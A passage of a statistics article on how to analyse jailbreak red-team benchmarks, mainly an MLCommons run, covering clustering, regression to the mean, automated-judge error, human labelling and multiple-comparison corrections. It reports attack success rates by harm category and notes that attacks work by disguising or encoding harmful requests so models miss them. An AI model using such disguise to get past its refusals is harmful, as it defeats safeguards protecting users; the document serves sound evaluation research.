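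The within-prompt correlation ρ measures how strongly answers to the same prompt agree. It is 0 if they agree no more than any two answers in the category, and 1 if all answers to a prompt are the same. With k answers per prompt, clustering multiplies the squared standard error of a rate by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 9.7 when there are 88 answers per prompt, so the 2,112 answers carry as much information as 218 independent ones. Doubling the number of attacks would raise that figure only to 228, while doubling the number of prompts would raise it to 435.

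Pairing, the use of the same prompts with and without an attack, works in the opposite direction, because part of an easy prompt's influence cancels out in the difference. How much cancels depends on the correlation c between a prompt's underlying plain and attacked rates. For a category with baseline rate b and attack success rate a, let B = b(1 − b) and A = a(1 − a). Then:

squared standard error of the rise = [B(1 + 7ρ)/8 + A(1 + 87ρ)/88 − 2cρ√(AB)] ÷ 24

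This assumes the same ρ with and without an attack. It gives the following values of Q, which has to exceed 18.3 for significance at the 5% level:

| Within-prompt correlation ρ | Q if c = 0 | Q if c = 0.5 | Q if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31 | 39 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 29 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 19 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 15 | 47 |

The last column is optimistic because some requests survive rewriting or encoding better than others. In the middle column, the evidence for a real difference between categories is strong at a correlation of 0.1, borderline at 0.2 and absent at 0.3. The published table contains only category totals, so readers cannot tell which row applies.

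An analyst can account for both clustering and pairing by subtracting each prompt's plain rate from its attacked rate, which gives 24 rises per category, and then comparing the categories using the spread of those rises. With the published averages, the categories differ significantly if the standard deviation of the rises within a category is below about 19 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points if all answers were independent. MLCommons has kept the records needed for this calculation and could publish that one standard deviation without revealing any prompts.

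The models form clusters too. The rises averaged about 21 points on the three smaller models and 7.57 on all eight, so the five larger models must have averaged about −0.5. If attacks had no effect on the larger models' answers on violent crimes, the smaller ones would need an average rise of about 40 points to produce the published eight-model average of 15. The finding that attacks work better on violent crimes could therefore hold only for the three smaller models. Checking this would require the rates for each model in each category, which MLCommons has not published.

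### Points, ratios or odds

Which category shows the largest effect also depends on whether the analyst reports a difference or a ratio. Increases from 5% to 10% and from 15% to 20% are both 5 percentage points, but the first doubles the rate and the second multiplies it by 1.33, as in an example from *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025).

A difference in effect between subgroups can be statistically significant when measured in percentage points but not when measured as a risk ratio. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) describes a trial of ultrasound scans for babies with suspected hip problems. Where doctors had strong suspicions, 97% of the unscanned babies were treated, compared with 68% of the scanned babies. Where suspicions were moderate, the figures were 32% and 28%. The interaction test gave a p-value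 of 0.14 for risk ratios and below 0.001 for odds ratios and for differences in points. The fall from 97% to 68% is a relative cut of about 30%. The same relative cut would take 32% to 23%, not far from the observed 28%, while the same fall in points would take it to about 4%.

Six of the MLCommons categories look like this on four scales:

| Harm category | Attack success rate | Rise (points) | Ratio to baseline | Odds ratio |
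|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 16.7% | 15.1 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 17.9% | 14.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Non-violent crimes | 20.5% | 11.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 14.8% | 9.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Intellectual property | 22.7% | 8.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Sexual content | 17.7% | −2.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Of the eleven categories, violent crimes rank first by rise, ratio and odds ratio but only ninth by attack success rate. Child sexual exploitation ranks fifth by rise, third by ratio and last by attack success rate. Someone who wanted to make a particular category look safe or dangerous could often do so by choosing the scale. The ratio of 10.7 for violent crimes is also imprecise. Because its baseline includes only three harmful answers, its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 33, even if all answers were independent.

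The differences between categories remain when the scale changes. If the answers are independent, Q is about 52 for both ratios and odds ratios. White and Elbourne explain that a change of scale can usually remove a difference in the size of an effect but not in its direction. The 2.6-point fall for sexual content would be a difference in direction if it were real, but its standard error is 3.0 points, so it could easily be chance.

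They recommend that investigators choose one scale in advance, the one on which they expect the effect to be most similar across subgroups, and they illustrate the choice with vaccination. Suppose 20% of people in one area and 80% in another are unvaccinated, and a campaign would halve the first figure to 10%. If the second area has just had no campaigns before, the same campaign should halve its figure too, to 40%. If people there distrust vaccines, the campaign will do less, perhaps reducing the figure to 64%, which is the same change in odds as in the first area. A red team would need a similar theory of why models answer some plain requests more often than others. More simply, Hopewell and colleagues require reports of yes-or-no outcomes to give both the absolute and the relative effect. Readers can calculate either one if a red-team report prints the baseline rate and attack success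 rate side by side.

### Where low baselines come in

In the MLCommons table, categories with lower baseline rates tend to show larger rises under attack (correlation −0.91). Attack success rates vary much less between categories, from 14.8% to 22.7%, than the baseline rates for plain prompts, which range from 1.6% to 20.3%.

If all answers were independent, separate tests of the baseline rates and the attack success rates would give Q values of about 76 and 90. At a within-prompt correlation of 0.05, these values fall to 56 and 17, and at 0.1 they fall to 45 and 9. The baseline rates clearly differ between categories at any plausible correlation, but the attack success rates may not. The table therefore gives good evidence that models protect some categories better than others against plain requests, but much weaker evidence that attacks leave some categories more exposed.

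Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks disguise a request so that models no longer recognise it, which raises the success rate most in the categories that models usually refuse. The figures fit this well. If disguise removed every difference between categories, each would have an attack success rate of 18.65%. The rate would then rise by 17.1 points for violent crimes and fall by 1.7 points for sexual content. The observed changes are a rise of 15.1 points and a fall of 2.6 points.

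They also caution that categories with high baselines have less room to rise, but this explains little here because no baseline is above about 20%. If attacks broke through 8.5% of refusals in every category, the rise would be 8.4 points for violent crimes and 6.8 for sexual content. Having less room to rise therefore accounts for only 1.6 of the 17.8 points between the two categories.

How far a rate can fall matters far more. A rate that starts near zero cannot fall much, which is called a floor effect. Some models may learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, and three of the larger models did give fewer harmful answers under attack. If a model with average baseline rates refused every attacked prompt, its rate would fall by 1.6 points for violent crimes and 20.3 for sexual content. The categories would differ by nearly 19 points even though the model treated them identically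 under attack.

A team's choice of prompts can also produce low baselines through regression to the mean, because cases chosen for an extreme result usually come out less extreme the next time. MLCommons screened prompts on 12 models, dropped any prompt that drew fewer than two unsafe answers, and favoured the safest of the rest, so it gave priority to prompts with exactly two unsafe answers (a rate of 16.7%).

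If models give unsafe answers to every prompt in a category 5% of the time, about 10% of the prompts will still draw exactly two unsafe answers by luck. MLCommons started with roughly 1,000 prompts per category, so about 100 would qualify, enough to fill all 75 places on the shortlist. On a second test, the unsafe answer rate for the shortlisted prompts would fall back to 5%. Shortlisted prompts from a category with a true rate of 20% would look the same in the screening, but their rate would rise to 20% on the second test. The wide range of baseline rates in the final table is what one would expect if the prompts passed the same filter but came from categories with very different true rates.

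The team avoided the worst consequence by sending the chosen prompts to the models again and using the new answers as the baseline. Suppose it had reused the screening answers, and every chosen prompt had drawn exactly two unsafe answers. Violent crimes, the category with the largest rise, would then have shown no rise, with a baseline of 16.7% and an attack success rate of 16.67%.

Some regression to the mean should still occur if MLCommons repeats the run with new prompts. Chance accounts for about 13% of the variation in baseline rates between categories if answers are independent, and about 30% if the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.2. By this rough estimate, the baseline for violent crimes would be between 3% and 4.5% instead of 1.6%, and the 15-point rise would shrink to between 12 and 14 points.

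Two other features of the selection could make the rises larger than they would be for ordinary harmful requests. The reviewers who chose the final 24 prompts favoured short, direct ones that suited rewriting by many different attacks. The prompts also came from the public half of the MLCommons collection, so developers may have trained their models to refuse them in plain form, which would lower the baseline without necessarily helping against attacks. (Errors by the automated judge are another possible source of differences, which the next section examines.)

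MLCommons plans to take its next set of base prompts from the hidden half, and describes the 24-prompt baseline as the smallest sample in the process and the easiest to enlarge. Adding a hundred plain prompts to each category would require only 8,800 more answers from the eight models, compared with roughly 23,000 for the attacks.

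## Could the automated judge create the difference?

The tests in the last section assume that every verdict is correct. But a judge that makes more mistakes on hate than on fraud can produce a difference between the two categories, and no significance test will show that the judge's errors caused it.

Two error rates matter. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it also marks as harmful. If a share α of all answers is truly harmful, the judge correctly flags TPR × α of the answers and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − α) of them, so on average:

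measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two models that both give harmful answers half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured attack success rate is 60% for model B and 46% for model A. This would happen if the judge flags 90% of B's harmful answers and 30% of its safe ones, but 76% of A's harmful answers and 16% of its safe ones. The measured rates can differ despite equal accuracy because accuracy counts both kinds of error alike, while false positives raise the measured rate and misses lower it.

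The judge can also create a false difference between harm categories. Suppose 20% of answers are harmful for both fraud and hate, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in each category. If it also flags 5% of the safe fraud answers and 20% of the safe hate answers, the measured harm rates are 22% and 34%. With 100 independent answers per category, that 12-point gap has a p-value of about 0.06. With 1,000 per category, the p-value is practically zero, so collecting more data makes the false difference look more certain.

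A judge with the same error rates in every category can't create a difference, but it shrinks real ones to (TPR − FPR) times their true size, where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.

### Why some categories are harder to judge

A judge can check whether an answer about explosives contains quantities and steps. People agree less on what counts as hate speech, which Chouldechova and colleagues cite as an example of a contested harm. They add that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until someone has defined success.

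What counts as success also differs between harms. Nguyen and colleagues point out that help with a harmful activity may need to be correct and usable, whereas harassing text may be harmful in itself. A judge built to detect working instructions could miss a hateful speech, and one built to detect offensive language could wrongly flag a history of racism.

The MLCommons standard includes rules meant to allow for this. For hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content, a complete, reusable text can count as full help even if it contains no instructions. For child sexual exploitation, fiction is not exempt. These rules are sensible, but they give the judge a somewhat different task in each category.

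*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, provides some direct evidence by comparing GPT-4o's verdicts with those of human annotators. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.66 for offensive or hateful speech, 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. The order is what one would expect, but the gaps are modest and the annotators reviewed only a 5% sample. Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge's errors raise or lower a category's rate.

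Which category looks worst may depend on the choice of judge. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three judges flagged similar shares of answers overall (14%, 17% and 20%), but each was more sensitive to certain harms. WildGuard, for example, was more sensitive to hate speech and sexual harassment.

In medicine, part of this problem is called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that tests misclassify borderline cases most often, so a test's error rates depend on who takes it. A pregnancy test would look more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are clearly pregnant or clearly not, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy. For a jailbreak judge, flat refusals and complete instructions are the easy cases, and partial answers are the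 borderline ones. A category with many partial answers will produce more errors, even if the judge applies the same rule throughout.

### An impossible corrected rate

Maple and colleagues report that the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. They tuned it to miss few harmful answers, which tends to increase false positives.

If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

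true rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The judge's true positive rate is 100 − 16.4 = 83.6%. The correction changes the overall attack success rate from 18.65% to (18.65 − 37.9) ÷ (83.6 − 37.9), or −42%, and the baseline rate from 11.08% to −59%.

A negative rate is impossible. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers should flag about that share even when every answer is safe, but this one flagged only 18.65%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a result can arise when the assumed error rates are wrong or do not carry over from the sample used to measure them. In the benchmark itself, the judge's false positive rate can hardly have been above 19% for attacked answers or 11% for plain ones.

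MLCommons measured the judge against a calibration set of 859 human-labelled answers. The answers came from 15 base prompts, 12 models and 10 attacks; two attacks that the benchmark added later were missing. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on the final verdict, but one person labelled the rest.

The spectrum effect could explain the mismatch. For example, a judge might flag 2% of refusals and 50% of all other safe answers. If refusals make up a quarter of the safe answers in the calibration set, its false positive rate there is 38%. If they make up 80% of the safe answers in the benchmark, the rate falls to about 12%, and the corrected attack success rate would be about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a judge could have a 37.9% error rate in one set and a much lower one in another.

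The judge's actual error rates in the benchmark are therefore unknown, which makes the harm categories harder to compare. It flagged only 1.56% of answers to plain prompts about violent crimes, so its false positive rate there must have been low. If the rate was equally low for sexual content, nearly all of the 20.31% flagged in that category was flagged correctly, but a higher rate would mean that some of that figure is error. Maple and colleagues warn that errors may vary by type of harm. The selection of prompts could have made this worse, because prompts had to have answers flagged by the same judge, which favours prompts whose safe answers it tends to flag by mistake.

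False positives under attack could also partly explain why the attack success rates in the table are similar across categories. If the judge flagged 14% of safe answers under attack in every category and still caught 83.6% of harmful ones, the true rates would range from about 1% for child sexual exploitation to 12% for intellectual property. The rate for violent crimes would be about 4% instead of 16.67%, and most of its 15-point rise would disappear.

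There is some reason to suspect the automated judge. Attacked answers can arrive encoded or in odd formats, and Maple and colleagues say they are much harder to judge than ordinary ones. Chouldechova and colleagues cite judges that counted nonsense as successful jailbreaks. But three of the larger models had lower measured rates under attack than without it, which would be surprising if attacks greatly increased false positives on every model. MLCommons could check by having people read 100 of the flagged answers on violent crimes. If the 14% assumption were right, only about 19 of them would be harmful.

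### The same answers under different judges

Changing the judge can change the headline rate about threefold. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had five language models judge the same 6,840 attempted jailbreaks. Four judged between 58.3% and 66.5% of the attempts harmful, while the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged 20.0% harmful. The study counts a success only if at least four judges agree. This guards against one lenient judge, but agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right.

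For that, a tester needs human labels. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six published judges on two labelled sets: JailbreakQR, with 400 answers, and JailMeter-Eva, with 330 answers and no refusals. Five of the six methods need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five. The September 2026 results for two of the methods were:

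| Judge | Method | Set | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | Splits the request into sub-questions and scores each | JailbreakQR | 92.3% | 5.8% |
| JADES | The same | JailMeter-Eva | 95.2% | 3.9% |
| StrongREJECT | Checks for refusal, then scores detail and conviction | JailbreakQR | 89.5% | Not stated in the text |
| StrongREJECT | The same | JailMeter-Eva | 93.0% | Not stated in the text |

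HarmBench's trained classifier came third. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on JailMeter-Eva, but a judge that called every answer safe would have been 78% accurate, because only 73 of the 330 answers were harmful. Only 64.7% of the successes the JailbreakBench judge recorded were real.

Each labelled set came from a team that had also developed one of the six judges, so the set could have favoured that judge. However, JADES also came first on the JailMeter team's set. The more important limit is that Mu compares the judges by dataset, not by harm category, so a judge with a low overall error rate could still be unreliable on hate.

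A judge can also record mostly false successes and still produce a reasonable overall rate. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran two judges on 4 million answers from a small Qwen model under attack. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them and HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 answers by hand, setting aside 37 unclear ones, and estimated that 14% of Granite's recorded successes were actually harmful, compared with 79% of HarmBench's.

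HarmBench looks far better on that measure, but it caught only 30% of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, while Granite caught 85%. A hand check of 96 of the 3.8 million answers that both judges had rated safe found three harmful ones. Scaled up, this suggests a true rate of about 4%, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 9%. Granite's 4.4% may therefore be close to the truth even though six in seven of its recorded successes were false, because its misses offset its false positives. There is no reason to expect the same balance in every harm category. On the 20 hardest prompts, only 2 of the 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful.

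Judges can also err mainly by labelling harmful answers safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked 100 answers that GPT-4o mini had labelled harmful and 100 that it had labelled safe. People disagreed with 14 of the 200 labels, and 13 of those were harmful answers labelled safe. The paper describes its published rates as "mild under-estimates", but the size of the under-estimate depends on how many answers the judge labels safe. If it labels 90% safe and 13% of those are harmful, the measured rate of harmful answers is 10% and the true rate is about 22%.

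### How many human labels does each category need?

To compare categories, a tester should correct each category's results using the judge's error rates for that category. Edwards and colleagues allow pooled rates only if the errors are assumed not to differ between groups. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. In a test on exam questions, one judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, for the same model's answers, was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology. In one comparison of two models, using the same error rates for both gave a confident result in favour of the worse model.

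The number of labels depends on how good the judge is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the squared standard error of a corrected rate as:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

Here p is the measured rate over n answers, α is the corrected rate, and people have labelled m₀ safe answers and m₁ harmful ones. The division at the end magnifies errors when the judge is weak. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that small errors become large ones when TPR − FPR is about 0.44, and it is 0.46 for the MLCommons judge.

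The table applies the formula to a category with a true rate of 20%, a very large number of judged answers and a random sample of human labels:

| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers flagged | Labels for ±10 points | Labels for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 10% | 5% | 30 | 120 |
| Middling | 15% | 20% | 140 | 560 |
| MLCommons error rates | 16.4% | 37.9% | 400 | 1,590 |
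| None: people label a random sample | – | – | 60 | 250 |

A usable correction, accurate to within 5 points, therefore takes about 120 human-labelled answers per category with a very good judge and more than 500 with a middling one. With a middling or poor judge, estimating the rate from the human labels alone would be more efficient. Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

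Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the whole interval to less than 10 points, even with a judge that flags 30% of incorrect answers. The interval is that narrow partly because the corrected rate in the example is exactly zero, so the lower half falls below zero and is cut off. Most categories would need more labels to get an interval this narrow.

A correction based on too few labels can be almost meaningless. Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV rate of 5.3%, from rapid tests of 225 pregnant women, to 2.4%. The corrected rate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the false positive rate comes from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

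The number of labels needed doubles if the tester also wants to correct the baseline rate, since the judge may err differently on plain and attacked answers. These counts hold only if the answers are independent, so the labels should cover many base prompts. Spread evenly, the 859 MLCommons labels would give each harm category about 78 answers from one or two prompts. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of comic-strip jailbreaks, comes closer to what is needed. Eight trained annotators labelled 2,869 answers across ten harm categories, or about 287 per category. The answers in each category came from ten harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts.

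## How should many comparisons be corrected?

If no real differences exist, a red team that runs ten independent tests at the 0.05 threshold has a 40% chance of at least one false positive, even with a perfect judge. Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce that risk by requiring stronger evidence from each test. Each correction is designed to control one of two error rates.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, called the family. If a team holds this rate at 5% in each report, at least 95% of its reports will contain no false positives. The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the results reported as significant, counted as zero when no results are significant. If a team holds this rate at 5% and reports 40 significant differences, it should expect up to two of them to be false.

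An uncorrected 0.05 threshold controls neither rate. Suppose a team makes 100 comparisons, 20 of which involve a real difference, and has an 80% chance of detecting each real difference. It will find about 16 real differences and 4 false ones, so about a fifth of its findings will be wrong. If only 5 of the comparisons involve a real difference, it will find about 4 real differences and 5 false ones.

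### Three corrections on one list

Suppose a red team compares each of ten harm categories with the other nine and gets the p-values below. Six are under 0.05. The other columns give the threshold for each p-value under three corrections.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 (pass) | 0.0050 (pass) | 0.005 (pass) |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 (pass) | 0.010 (pass) |
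| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 (pass) |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 (pass) |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For ten tests the threshold becomes 0.005, which only one category meets. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, even if the tests are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

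Holm's method works through the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares each one with 0.05 divided by the number of tests still undecided, which is 10, then 9, then 8, and stops at the first failure. The second p-value, 0.0053, passes because it is below 0.05 ÷ 9 (about 0.0056), and the third fails.

These easier thresholds do not weaken the guarantee. Suppose seven of the ten categories have no real difference. Before the first false positive, the method can have passed at most the three real differences, so at least seven tests remain and the threshold is at most 0.05 ÷ 7. A false positive requires one of the seven p-values to fall below that threshold by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. Holm's method therefore keeps the chance of any false positive to the same 5% limit as Bonferroni's and never passes fewer results, but Bonferroni's converts more easily into confidence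 intervals. With ten categories, a team can report 99.5% intervals, which are 43% wider than 95% ones, and there is at least a 95% chance that all ten contain the true values.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It compares the p-value at rank k with a threshold of k × 0.05 ÷ 10 and finds the highest rank at which the p-value is no greater than its threshold, which here is the fourth. Every result up to that rank counts as significant, even if it missed its own threshold. If the fourth and fifth p-values had been 0.022 and 0.024, both would have counted as significant, because the fifth is below its threshold of 0.025, even though the fourth is above its threshold of 0.02.

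The procedure's guarantee applies to the list as a whole. The category with a p-value of 0.019 is much more likely to be a false finding than the one with 0.001, so a writer who puts a single category in a headline cannot claim a 5% error rate for it. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated in certain ways. A stricter version of the procedure that works under any correlation would pass only one category here.

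The MLCommons run shows how much the choice of correction can matter with real data. Its 11 harm categories form 55 pairs. Under the middle assumptions used earlier (a within-prompt correlation of 0.1, and a correlation of 0.5 between a prompt's plain and attacked rates), the two categories differ in their rise under attack with a p-value below 0.05 in 14 pairs. Two of these differences remain significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction, and five after Benjamini–Hochberg. All five are between violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons or non-violent crimes and either sexual content or self-harm.

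### Correlated tests

Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when tests largely repeat one another. If a team tests ten categories on eight identical models, it has 80 comparisons but only ten different results. Bonferroni would still lower the threshold from 0.005 (0.05/10) to 0.000625 (0.05/80).

A permutation method takes the overlap into account by using the data themselves. To compare harm categories, a team could:

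1. calculate the rise under attack for each base prompt on each model
2. shuffle the category labels among the prompts, keeping each prompt's results on all models together
3. recalculate every comparison, divided by its standard error, and record only the largest
4. repeat this 10,000 times.

A real comparison is significant if it exceeds the largest shuffled comparison in at least 95% of the repetitions. Identical models remain identical in every shuffle, so the threshold stays roughly where it would be for ten tests. Keeping each prompt's results together also accounts for clustering. The method assumes that prompts would vary equally in every category if the categories did not differ.

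The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible value is about 0.001, so even the largest difference could not pass a Bonferroni threshold for 80 tests.

### Testing in a fixed order

A team can use the full 0.05 threshold for every test if it writes down the order of the tests in advance. It first tests whether the attack works overall. If that result is significant, it tests the harm categories one at a time and stops at the first result that is not significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive to 5%, because the first test with no real difference behind it has a 5% chance of being significant, and no later false positive can occur unless it is.

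The drawback is that the findings depend heavily on the order in which the categories are tested. With the ten p-values above, a team that had planned to start with the categories at 0.012, 0.03, 0.041 and 0.001 could report all four, but a team that had planned to start with the one at 0.22 could report none, not even the category at 0.001.

Using Holm's method for the categories after the overall test keeps the chance of a false positive under control. If a team instead tests every category at 0.05 after a significant overall result, it loses its protection against false positives whenever the attack has a real overall effect. Starting with Q, the test for any difference between categories, has a similar weakness. If one category out of ten is truly different, Q will often be significant, and nine independent tests of the others at 0.05 would then have a 37% chance of producing at least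 one false positive.

### What counts as one family?

A benchmark the size of the MLCommons run could have a family of one comparison or of nearly a thousand:

| Comparisons in the family | Number | Bonferroni threshold | Data needed, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category, named in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 11 categories | 11 | 0.0045 | 1.7 |
| 11 categories on each of 8 models | 88 | 0.00057 | 2.3 |
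| The same for each of 11 attacks | 968 | 0.00005 | 3.0 |

The last column shows how much data is needed to keep an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Correcting for 968 comparisons requires about three times as much data per comparison as testing one, a moderate increase next to the 16-fold increase that comparing subgroups can require even without correction.

No formula determines which comparisons to correct together as a family, but a sensible rule is to include every comparison that could have led to the same claim. If the team would have announced a weakness in whichever category came out worst, the family should include all the categories. Otherwise the team could weaken the correction by splitting its results between papers. Ten categories split evenly between two papers would face a Bonferroni threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.005, and two categories would pass instead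 of one.

Benjamini–Hochberg can also be gamed by adding tests. Suppose the team adds ten comparisons with obvious answers, such as whether a model trained to refuse is safer than one trained never to refuse, and each has a p-value below 0.0001. These take the first ten ranks and push the harm categories into ranks with looser thresholds. The category with a p-value of 0.03 now passes, although the team has no new evidence about it. Under Holm's method, the added tests would not change which harm categories pass.

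In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful prompts with various images to five models to find out what makes an image help a jailbreak succeed. Their main analysis used Holm's method separately for each model and experiment, so each family usually had three comparisons. They acknowledge that this is "generous" compared with correcting for the roughly thirty tests in the paper.

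Whether one result is significant depends on how many comparisons are corrected together. Replacing random noise with ordinary photographs in part of the image raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 24% to 31%. The p-value was 0.018 before correction and 0.055 after Holm's correction for three comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for thirty would make it 0.54.

Chen and colleagues also corrected 13 tests together as one family, using tests for which they had three answers per prompt. Five passed under both Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg. All five had a p-value of 0.0001, the smallest their permutation test could produce, and the next smallest was 0.25. The five would have passed even in a family of 500, so the family's size hardly matters for them. But the team chose three answers per prompt after seeing single-answer results, and calls for a replication with the plan fixed in advance. Two of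 the five tests also used overlapping images, so they are not two separate discoveries.

Collecting more answers changed some conclusions more than any correction did. With one answer per prompt, shrinking the text in the image seemed to raise the success rate on Gemma 3 by 7 points, with a p-value of 0.003 after correction within the experiment. With three answers per prompt, the rise was 1.2 points and the p-value was 0.36. In thirty tests, luck alone can produce at least one p-value of 0.003 or less up to 9% of the time.

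The paper describes success rates by harm category for GPT-4o without claiming that the categories differ, and that caution is justified. For one attack, the rates range from 20% for illegal goods and services to 42% for disinformation and deception. With about 52 prompts per category, a test of those two alone would give a p-value of about 0.01. But that pair has the largest gap of the 15 possible pairs, and a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to about 0.2.

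Medicine has no single rule for correcting multiple comparisons either. The CONSORT guideline (Hopewell and colleagues) lists multiplicity among the limitations a trial report should discuss where relevant, but does not prescribe one statistical method for every trial.

### How sure is the ranking?

Reports often make claims about rank, such as which attack is strongest or which category is weakest. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) put confidence intervals on the ranks themselves to avoid the winner's curse. They compared ten attack methods, most of which involved further training of the target model. One method scored highest on nearly every model. The intervals supported calling it the best against GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but only among the best two against Claude 3 Haiku and the best three against Gemini 1.5 Flash.

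One way to build such intervals is to compare every pair of categories, correcting for all the comparisons at once. If two categories have significantly higher rates than fraud, fraud can rank no higher than third. If four have significantly lower rates, fraud must rank at least four places above the bottom. The correction covers whichever category comes first, so the interval remains valid even when the category is chosen for its rank.

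In the MLCommons run, violent crimes had the largest rise under attack. With a Bonferroni correction for 55 pairs and the clustering assumed above, its rise is significantly larger than that of only one other category, sexual content, so its rank could be anywhere from first to tenth. Even if every answer were independent, the interval would run from first to seventh. A rank interval does not adjust the measured rate, so the winner's curse still inflates it.

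### The case against correcting

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990) that routine correction wrongly treats chance as the default explanation for everything in the data, whereas scientists study nature because they expect to find regularities. Correction also reduces false positives but makes researchers miss more real effects, and Rothman thought they should be willing to follow leads that might turn out to be wrong.

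Both points apply to red teams. Developers' training probably creates real differences between harm categories, and missing a weakness can have serious consequences, while a false alarm may only require another batch of prompts. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a weakness at the 0.05 threshold, a Bonferroni correction for 11 categories cuts that chance to 49%.

But Rothman's argument works best when readers can see all the comparisons and someone follows up on the promising results. Otherwise a chance result remains in the literature as a finding.

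In *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima (2012) object to correction for a different reason. They think true differences are rarely exactly zero, so the more serious errors are getting the direction of a difference wrong or exaggerating its size. If luck raises a category's measured rate to 90%, a Bonferroni correction widens the interval around that estimate but doesn't change the estimate. Gelman, Hill and Yajima would instead adjust the estimate with a multilevel (or hierarchical) model, which treats the categories as members of a larger group.

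### Partial pooling

Such a model uses partial pooling, which makes each category's estimate a compromise between its own rate and the overall rate:

- pooled estimate = w × category rate + (1 − w) × overall rate
- w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across categories, and s is the standard error of the category's measured rate. Noisy categories have a large s and move furthest towards the average.

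Suppose an attack succeeds on 9 of 10 fraud prompts, the overall rate is 50% and the between-category spread is 10 points. Then s² is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.025, using the overall rate because the observed 90% would make the result look more precise than it is. Since τ² is 0.01, w is 0.01 ÷ 0.035, or about 0.29. The pooled estimate is 0.29 × 90% + 0.71 × 50%, or about 61%. Adding 25 imaginary prompts, half of them successful, to the ten real ones would give the same result.

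The estimate depends on the number of prompts and on the spread:

| Between-category spread | Estimate after 9 of 10 | Estimate after 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 54% | 70% |
| 10 points | 61% | 82% |
| 20 points | 75% | 88% |

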